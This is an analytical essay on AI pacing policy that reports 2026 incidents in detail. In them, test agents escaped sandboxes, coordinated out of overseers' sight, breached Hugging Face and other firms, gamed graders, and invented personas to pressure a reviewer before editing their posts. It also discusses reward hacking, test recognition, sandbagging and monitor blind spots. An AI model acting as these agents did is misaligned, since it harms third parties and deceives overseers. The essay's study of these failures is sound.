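Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI, signed the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause for six months. He now expects governments to act quickly, as they did when they understood the danger of COVID-19, according to Vesti.bg's *Идва ли COVID моментът за AI?*, a Bulgarian account of an interview in the Guardian. The article also describes a letter in which 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, called the situation an emergency.

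Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, explained the underlying problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A capable robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it has no wish to survive. Russell proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction. He has long argued that developers, like aircraft makers, should have to show that a system is safe before releasing it.

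Neither man sells a frontier model, but Bengio has an interest in the outcome. He runs LawZero, a non-profit developing a system to watch AI agents and flag dangerous behaviour. Canada and Germany have promised it up to C$300 million, and its other backers include Nvidia, according to Standart's *Кръстникът на изкуствения интелект със спешен призив*, also in Bulgarian. Governments that fear rogue agents are more likely to fund such work. But Nvidia's chief executive calls AI risks overblown, so Bengio's warnings do not suit all of his backers.

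### Some harms cannot be undone

Learning from accidents works only when the damage stops and somebody can withdraw the faulty product. An engineered virus would keep spreading after the first outbreak, and nobody could withdraw a model that had copied itself onto computers its developers cannot reach.

Irreversibility changes the decision even when the probability of harm stays the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model now instead of in a year brings $10 billion in benefits but carries a 2% chance of a hidden flaw causing $1 trillion in damage. A year of testing would reveal the flaw. If people could stop the damage at $50 billion, the expected loss from releasing now would be $1 billion, and they should release. If they could not stop it, the expected loss would be $20 billion, and they should wait. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out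 the general principle that waiting has a value of its own when a decision is permanent and better information is on the way. They applied it to building projects that would permanently destroy a natural area.

The last condition matters because, if the year of testing reveals nothing, the government has given up $10 billion and faces the same gamble as before. The argument from irreversibility therefore depends on having a good answer to Amodei's old question about what to do with the time.

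Deaths caused by delay are also irreversible, so irreversibility alone does not settle the matter. The argument is strongest for harms that would keep growing or leave society unable to recover.

### Capabilities grow faster than the means of checking them

Testing takes time, and models keep improving while testers work. British testers estimated that the length of some cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months. At that rate, by the end of a three-month study of one model, the newest models can handle tasks about 30% longer. If the doubling time fell to four months, the gap after a study of the same length would be nearly 70%.

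AI may be speeding up its own development. The Straits Times reports a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. More capable models also take more work to check. A tester can read a one-page answer in a few minutes, but an agent that works for two days leaves a very long record, and a serious mistake may be anywhere in it.

AI could speed up the checking too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to help detect deception, and it probably will, but it is hard to know when to trust the checker. If developers train both systems in the same way, both may have the same fault, and the checker may miss it in the other model. At LawZero, Bengio is trying to avoid this problem by training the checker without the usual trial-and-error method, which he blames for systems that pursue their goals recklessly.

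Amodei's waiting period gives safety researchers a head start. During the 14 days, Anthropic will not use a new model for research into making future models more capable, but the rule does not prevent its staff from using the model for safety work.

The head start under Anthropic's current 14-day rule is a small part of the time that Dario Amodei himself thinks necessary. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei recommends for a law, add up to 12 to 18 months, which is roughly the "extra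 year or two" Amodei asked for in September.

### Firms pay for only part of the harm

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent a disaster whose damage would far exceed its assets, and competition makes this problem worse.

Suppose two rival companies each have a new model whose expected damage is $10 billion, of which the company itself would bear only $1 billion. Three months of work would remove the danger. If both companies wait, neither loses customers to the other, and the delay costs each of them $0.5 billion. If only one waits, it loses $6 billion in business, $5 billion of which goes to its rival.

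Each company would lose $0.5 billion if both waited, compared with $1 billion if both released. But if one waits, the other can gain $4 billion by releasing, after accounting for its expected loss. If one releases, the other loses $6 billion by waiting and only $1 billion by releasing. Each company therefore releases its model whatever it expects the other to do. The public bears $18 billion in expected damage that neither company will pay for.

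This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the best answer to Sacks when he tells Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team, described a similar problem in a post quoted in FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Anthropic CEO warns AI could take over the internet within a year*. He wrote that many safety researchers feel that their companies are "trapped in a race". The personal essay *We Should Slow Down* (2026) adds that the two leading companies have debts to pay and valuations to justify, which makes waiting even harder.

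The events of 2026 only partly fit this model. Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks and OpenAI paused one for two weeks, both without waiting for a law. Market leaders can evidently exercise some restraint, but these delays were short, and a company in third place might not have risked even that.

Amodei also believes that competition can improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. This probably works for practices that recruits and customers can see, but it is less likely to work for a dull precaution deep in the training process. Amodei does not rely on competition. In the passages of his November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he asks for regulation in addition to existing liability law and says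 that neither is enough alone.

### Proof may come too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is part of everyday life and expensive to change. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Nobody could have written good rules about traffic deaths or suburban sprawl from that evidence, and by the time better evidence was available, people had built their cities around the car.

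The "evidence dilemma" in the International AI Safety Report is a similar argument, but it emphasizes speed more. Cars spread over decades, so governments had time to correct their early mistakes, whereas AI capabilities can change considerably within a year. There might also be no conclusive evidence of some dangers until they cause a disaster.

Bengio's comparison with COVID-19 is less reassuring than he intends. Governments acted quickly in 2020, but only after the virus had spread. If infections double every three days, a government that waits two weeks for better data faces about 25 times as many cases. The Royal Society fellows fear this kind of delay, and wrote that it may be too late to act by the time the danger is obvious to the public.

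Acting early also has drawbacks. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei feared that laws written in advance would miss the real dangers, as he had seen happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He wrote in June that 95% of the effort to comply with a rigid list of requirements was likely to go to things that hardly mattered. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their tests and incidents, hoping the evidence would later allow better rules. By June 2026, Amodei thought that evidence was available.

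Governments could soften this dilemma in two ways. They can decide in advance which test results will trigger which measures, so that they do not have to start debating a response after a bad result. They can also require developers to produce evidence of safety before release, as Russell proposes, so that a lack of evidence delays the release instead of putting the public at risk. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, mentioned both approaches.

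Without limits, however, the argument that "it may be too late" could justify a rule against any imaginable danger. Governments could reasonably require a plausible account of how the harm would happen, and prefer measures they can easily undo. A legislature can repeal a testing requirement that turns out to be pointless more easily than it can rebuild an industry that has moved abroad.

### Reasons to doubt the warnings

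People have been wrong about AI dangers before. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, but that model now looks harmless. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted to pause the training of anything stronger than GPT-4. Laboratories trained much stronger models, and no catastrophe followed. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Amodei comparing the language of some warnings from 2023 and 2024 to religion or science fiction, although he also wrote that real danger was considerably closer in 2026.

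False alarms are a good reason to trust the people who raised them less, but they are weak evidence against a different warning based on different evidence. Amodei's prediction about a botnet at least has a time frame of 6 to 12 months, which runs from March to September 2027. But he predicted what a swarm could do, not what one would do, so a year without an incident would not prove him wrong. Independent testers would have to measure the capability to check his prediction.

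The commercial objection is harder to dismiss. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect Anthropic from newer competitors, and notes that the company is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but compares the plan to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Banks have supervisors on their premises, as Amodei says, but Karpf points out that the law puts them there. Evaluators who have no legal backing and work beside much better-paid Anthropic staff may well end up applying for jobs at the company.

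Bengio replies that slowing down would cost the leading companies a great deal of money. That is true if they really slow down, but they would lose much less if everyone else had to slow down too. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) therefore separates the promise that binds Anthropic from the demands that would also bind its rivals. Admitting evaluators costs money and means giving up some secrecy, so it is some evidence of sincerity, while asking for limits on the whole industry is much weaker evidence.

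Anthropic's lobbying is even better evidence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes many of the proposals in Amodei's November essay but told readers to judge the company by its actions, according to Common Dreams. He said the one federal bill its lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophe was imminent. Bullock added that Anthropic could prove him wrong by publicly supporting a strong bill.

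Some people who warn about AI keep building it. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Amodei answers that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains why he thinks it is possible, or how he would find out if it were not.

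This is a fair criticism of Amodei, but his decision to keep developing AI gives a government little reason to think the risk is low. He could believe the danger is serious and still continue, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma carries on even when everyone would be better off stopping.

A safety problem is unresolved, in the sense that matters here, when nobody can give a trustworthy estimate of the risk. By that definition, many dangerous technologies count as resolved, because their risks can be estimated reliably even when they are high. This answers the objection that no technology is ever resolved because some risk always remains, as it does in flying. Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero, and aviation regulators don't require zero risk. They require makers of large airliners to show that a catastrophic failure of a system is extremely improbable, conventionally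 less than one in a billion for each hour of flight, and engineers have methods for estimating that probability.

### Testing, pacing and halting

People who agree that the safety problems are serious want quite different things from a government.

Supporters of testing ask for qualified evaluators, a threshold for deciding which models to test, and the power to block a release. Amodei wanted this in June, and most of it resembles how governments already regulate drugs and aircraft. Of the three policies, it restricts companies the least, since a model that passes can go on sale. But it depends on the tests being good enough, and Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think they are not. They warn that companies might continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

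Pacing requires a government to act before release, while companies are training models and using them internally. It would need on-site evaluators and a way to measure how fast capabilities are growing. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers pacing to a pause. Checking from outside is even harder because, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out, a data centre training a successor model looks the same as one answering questions about recipes. A waiting period avoids part of the problem, because an evaluator with access to the company's records can check a date more easily than a rate of progress.

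Those who want a halt think that slowing down only postpones the disaster. Häggström compares Amodei's plan to easing off the accelerator in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, takes the same view in Vennavally-Rao's *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* (2026). In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Congress would have to define the banned AI in law before anyone had built it, and find a way to enforce the ban on companies that have every reason to build systems as close to the legal limit as possible.

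A commenter on *ai pause will likely backfire*, an older forum post, suggested that progress might partly catch up after a temporary pause, so that powerful AI would arrive later but the last and most dangerous stretch would go by faster. Researchers would keep having ideas during the pause, and chipmakers would keep making chips. The Sanders–Casar bill tries to avoid this by ending the pause only when new rules are in place, though a future Congress under pressure to restart AI development could pass weak ones.

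The choice between these policies depends mostly on how much one trusts the tests. If the tests can reliably detect a dangerous model, a government needs little more than the power to act on the results. If they could become reliable with another year or two of research, pacing makes sense. Someone who thinks no test will be good enough in time has reason to want a halt rather than a better-funded institute.

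## How serious the unresolved safety problems are

Until July 2026, most evidence that AI agents would break rules to finish a task came from simulations designed to provoke that behaviour. Then, within three weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British institute each disclosed that models being tested had acted against real people or organisations without permission. These incidents are the best evidence available because they were unintended.

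### OpenAI and the breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it and searched other companies' systems for answers. They got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

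The agents were also supposed to work alone. Instead, they used a shared internal service as a message board to pool discoveries and divide up the work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May. One internal team noticed an agent using the board in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. The people who handled a security incident on 5 July still did not know the board existed. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

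The agents were trying to cheat on the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the breach came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer by then, but they had worked out from public documents that the grader might also check how they got it, so they kept going. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the agents gained no points by breaking into a company.

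Some of the agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. It took this message for permission.

The known damage was modest. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. OpenAI paused one kind of training on the models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff who receive a severe alert cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the work.

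OpenAI's investigation gives people who oppose safety rules some support. When OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's current monitoring system would also have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. On this view, OpenAI had good protections but had not turned them on. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues similarly in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. He calls the breach more of a containment story than an attacker story and says that long-established security practice still decides the outcome.

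That is fair about the breach itself, but it does not explain why the agents tried to break in. OpenAI also found that probing of off-limits systems became more common during a training run that fed into the main model involved, and that the training sometimes rewarded this behavior. Switching on a monitor is much easier than finding every training exercise, among a vast number, that teaches a model to cheat. Overall, the incident supports the case for caution, mostly because a well-funded company received several warnings over seven weeks and failed to understand them.

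### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins, which it reported on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth in a batch of transcripts it had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the contractor Irregular. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

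| Model | What it did | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacked an outsider's machine after breaking its intended target by accident | Gained administrator access and credentials, and saw one person's details | Hardly ever considered that the machine might belong to an outsider |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | Took credentials, reached several hundred rows of company data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
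| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious code on a public software registry | 15 real systems ran the code, and the model reached a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Gained access to that company's systems | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

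The Opus 4.6 case is the least worrying. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent* reports that the model tried eight times to abandon the exercise after breaking its target, but had no way to exit. A working exit would probably have prevented the episode.

In July Anthropic thought these cases were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had been told that nothing around them was real, so they treated real systems as if they were fake. By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind. It restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might cause real harm, but it continued much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history were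 much more likely to interpret it as real. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The research model that stopped also looks less impressive than it did in July, because it kept attacking in most restarts.

This correction is a stronger argument for caution than the break-ins are. Anthropic's first reading was wrong in the company's own favor, and an outsider could not have corrected it without the transcripts and the model. The company had told Congress that misconfiguration was the best explanation. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it later reversed that position. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the reversal.

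The best evidence for the other side is that newer models do better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is real progress within months, but 30% is still high. The figure is also hard to interpret, because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

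Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Another kind, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on that reasoning and also treated the situation as unreal. Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that AI will help catch deceptive AI depends on fixing this weakness.

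Since the incidents, Anthropic has asked outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved, and to tell the model what it is not allowed to do rather than what it supposedly cannot do. Problems continued. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026), a Brazilian report, describes a test in which the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a web page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip, which the police system marked as spam. Anthropic then restricted internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its controls work.

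### Meta and the British institute

Much less is known about Meta's case. Jyoti Mann reported in The Information (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*) that the model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company and changed its internal systems. Irregular had built this test too, and had again left internet access open by mistake. Meta confirmed to Fortune that it had had an incident like those at other companies and promised a full retrospective (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Mark Zuckerberg the next day, raising doubts about Meta's containment, its monitoring and how it approves tests with reduced safeguards. The case shows that the problem reached a third developer, but without Meta's own account it adds little else to either side of the debate.

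The British institute's case is better documented. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, for which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35. In the worst episode, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier posts to look innocent, and the volunteer refused to approve the code.

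The institute found no real-world harm. It stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. In some runs, the instructions had misled the agent into thinking that no legitimate solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

A rate of 9 in 43 does not show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, where safeguards are on and few people ask for a cyberattack, but it does make the behaviour hard to dismiss as a freak event. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. The British institute has no product to sell, and it had to admit that its own precautions had fallen behind. However, a careful code reviewer was enough to stop the attack, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend ordinary defences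 of this sort.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. The incidents vary in severity, and no one knows how many millions of runs were uneventful, so the rate of such incidents is unknown.

### Software flaws

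The same skills are also useful to defenders. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and gave the model only to selected partners, mainly to find and fix flaws in their software. According to Dario Amodei, Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards. The US government briefly restricted them that month.

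A test of Mythos had given an early warning of the summer's trouble. A researcher asked an early version to escape from a sealed test computer and send a message. It did, and then, without being asked, took further steps to get broad internet access, as Metz recounts in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. Access to Mythos was restricted, but Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a contractor's employee got in and let colleagues use the model too.

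More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and found that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

AI has so far greatly increased the number of software flaws discovered without making the average flaw more likely to be used in an attack. Opponents of regulation can cite this as a good argument against panic. But because the total has doubled, so has the number of flaws that attackers used. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws mean about 1,400 used in attacks, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. The 1.4% figure also leaves out flaws that attackers exploit without anyone noticing, and attackers have had little time to use those from October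 and November. Cyber risk seems to have grown without getting out of control, and much depends on whether defenders can patch flaws as fast as AI finds them.

Safeguards can hinder defenders. Analysts investigating the July breach of Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model because the guardrails of commercial AI models hampered their work, according to iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face*. The programmer Simon Willison calls the breach the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting software security. This is some of the best evidence for the progress side, since a safety measure slowed the victim of an AI attack, but special access for defenders would also solve the problem.

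### What outside reviewers found

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and colleagues published in February, contains evidence for both sides. It concluded that AI systems then lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, though they were improving at several of them. It also noted that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release, and that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. The reassuring first conclusion has held up least well, because agents organised themselves on OpenAI's servers five months later.

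The British institute's findings on safeguards are more encouraging. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold, to several hours. Developers can evidently improve safeguards against misuse by working on them, which weakens the claim that these problems are intractable. But a determined group could easily spend several hours finding a jailbreak. These safeguards also don't protect against an agent that misbehaves while its developers are testing it with the safeguards off.

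In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security analyst's blog rud.is, highlights two other admissions by the company. A gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse went unnoticed for eleven months, and its models now score so high on its best tests of whether AI can automate research that it can no longer learn much from those tests. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test could deliberately do badly on it.

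METR's outside review of the misalignment section followed on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that the previous report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

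In the October review, independent experts with access to confidential material agreed that the risk was low. This counts heavily against claims that today's models are about to cause a catastrophe, and a minister who wants to put off binding rules can cite it. But supporters of rules can cite METR's reason, which was that the models are too weak to do great harm. The finding is therefore a poor basis for long-term policy. Training or safeguards that work may also keep the next model safe, but safety that depends on weakness shrinks with each improvement, and companies are working as hard as they can to make their models more capable.

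### Whether training breeds unwanted aims

Developers improve agents by giving them tasks and rewarding success. A model trained this way may learn to pursue the reward, or its grader's approval, instead of what its users want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking in versions of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, taken from successive stages of a single training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions sided with the grader more. This supports the case for caution because it suggests that the usual way of improving models can itself make them more prone to reward-seeking. However, the study covered only one run of an older model, and the omitted safety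 training is meant to counteract such tendencies.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes testing the same idea on a stronger model. Its researchers trained the model on 80 real exercises in which it could score well by cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor any of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far.

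Cheating in training seems to lead to worse behaviour, and cleaning up the training exercises seems to prevent much of it. That is encouraging, but the exercises are hard to keep clean. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing exercises faster than it could check them. It froze all changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the exercises in use as faulty. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings.

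AI can help fix some safety problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is the strongest recent evidence for the view that AI will solve its own safety problems, and it undercuts any plan that assumes safety research can go only as fast as people can do it.

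The important words in that title are "well-characterized". An agent can reduce a failure when someone has already identified it and found a way to score it. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not predict what Mythos 5 did, because nobody had thought to test a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Tests sometimes catch a problem in time, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but they can also give false reassurance. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs of one simulation. Several later Anthropic models never did, but Anthropic warned that they may have known about the test. In a newer set of simulations, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with a research project without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. The scenarios were chosen to find failures, so these numbers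 are a poor guide to how often such behavior occurs in practice.

### What would change a fair reader's mind

On this evidence, Trump's claim that the risk is a hoax is untenable, and so is the claim that existing models are about to escape human control. The problems are real, but the harm so far has been small. Further evidence could make the problems look more or less serious.

The most reassuring development would be for METR to reach its verdict for a different reason. If reviewers with full access concluded that a much more capable model was still low-risk because its safeguards and training had held up, the case for slowing down would be much weaker. It would also help if new models stopped when a target might be real, without needing unmistakable proof, and if large searches of company records found no more break-ins even as agents took on longer tasks. If a year of patching reduced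 the number of exploited flaws, not just their share, that would support the view that defenders will adapt.

The clearest sign that the problems are worse than they now appear would be a similar attack by an agent with its ordinary safeguards on. Every serious case in 2026 came from testing, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say that the protections on their released products would have stopped or greatly reduced the behaviour. One good counterexample would remove most of that reassurance. An agent that hid its actions from its own developer would do the same. Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases, but the agent that edited its posts in the British test came close to it. Either development would matter more than another high score on a test of dangerous abilities, since few people now doubt that agents have those abilities.

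### What outsiders cannot see

Companies still decide how much outsiders can learn. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face incident. That period excludes the missed warnings of May and June and the agents' deepest intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, on 19 July, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for information about both.

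Anthropic has given METR wider terms for reviewing its four cases: an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and access to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript but said in July that it could not release the others without exposing the victims. Protecting the victims is a legitimate reason to withhold those transcripts, but because the public cannot read them, an independent reviewer needs to.

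The material a company withholds can change an assessment of its safety. In METR's October review, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A review can avoid this gap. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and it states that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

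Governments add to the secrecy. Because the American institute's recent assessments are unpublished, the public cannot tell whether its testers found the same behaviour before the companies did.

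## Whether safety measures slow innovation or help it

Many company leaders say safety and innovation mostly do not conflict, because customers buy products they trust and research meant to make AI safe often makes it more useful. If they are right, a government gives up little by insisting on safety.

When six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned," as quoted by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. He also told reporters that the industry would have to invent new technology to make AI both more capable and safer, according to NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026). The accord similarly calls for safe development that "builds trust with customers and the public",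 according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that AI development should go more slowly than it could, because evaluations, monitoring and safety cases take time and resources. He wrote that "pacing will be well worth this cost", according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now writes one before any training run that it expects to "significantly increase capability". Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* summarises him as saying that these safeguards have significant costs, but he gave no figures.

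Both men could be right about the long run. A bridge that engineers have tested carries more traffic because drivers trust it, but the testing still delays its opening. A government deciding whether to require a safety measure needs to know what delay it would cause and who would benefit. Laws matter most for measures that don't pay for themselves, because companies already have good reason to adopt the ones that do.

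Neither Huang nor Altman is neutral. Huang sells chips to most of the companies that would slow down. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) groups him with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among the executives who play down the risk of runaway AI and stress each company's responsibility for its own products. The federal rules Altman supports would require his rivals to slow down too.

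### What customers will pay for

Customers will probably pay for safety when they would be harmed without it. A company that uses an AI agent to reorganise its accounts does not want the agent to delete them, or to report that it has finished when it hasn't. Huang is right that safety helps sell products when it prevents failures like these.

But customers have much less reason to pay for other people's safety. OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, which was not the customer running them. A law firm choosing between two models gains almost nothing if one is better at refusing to help a stranger make a virus. It may even prefer the less safe model if the safer one also refuses some of the firm's legitimate requests.

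Customers also find it hard to tell which model is safer. George Akerlof described the general problem in his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*. Buyers who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling them. Similarly, a developer that spends 10% more on safety cannot recover the money if customers cannot check the result.

An outside auditor that customers trust could solve this problem. A law requiring audits might then help careful developers compete, which is probably the best version of Huang's argument. The accord promises outside auditors, and Zuckerberg said the aim was to give customers confidence that the technology works as companies intend. Whether that confidence is justified depends on what the auditors can see and whether they can publish unfavorable findings.

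### What earlier regulation did to innovation

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses this threshold to measure how such requirements affect patenting. An early version of the study covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021), an American technology think tank.

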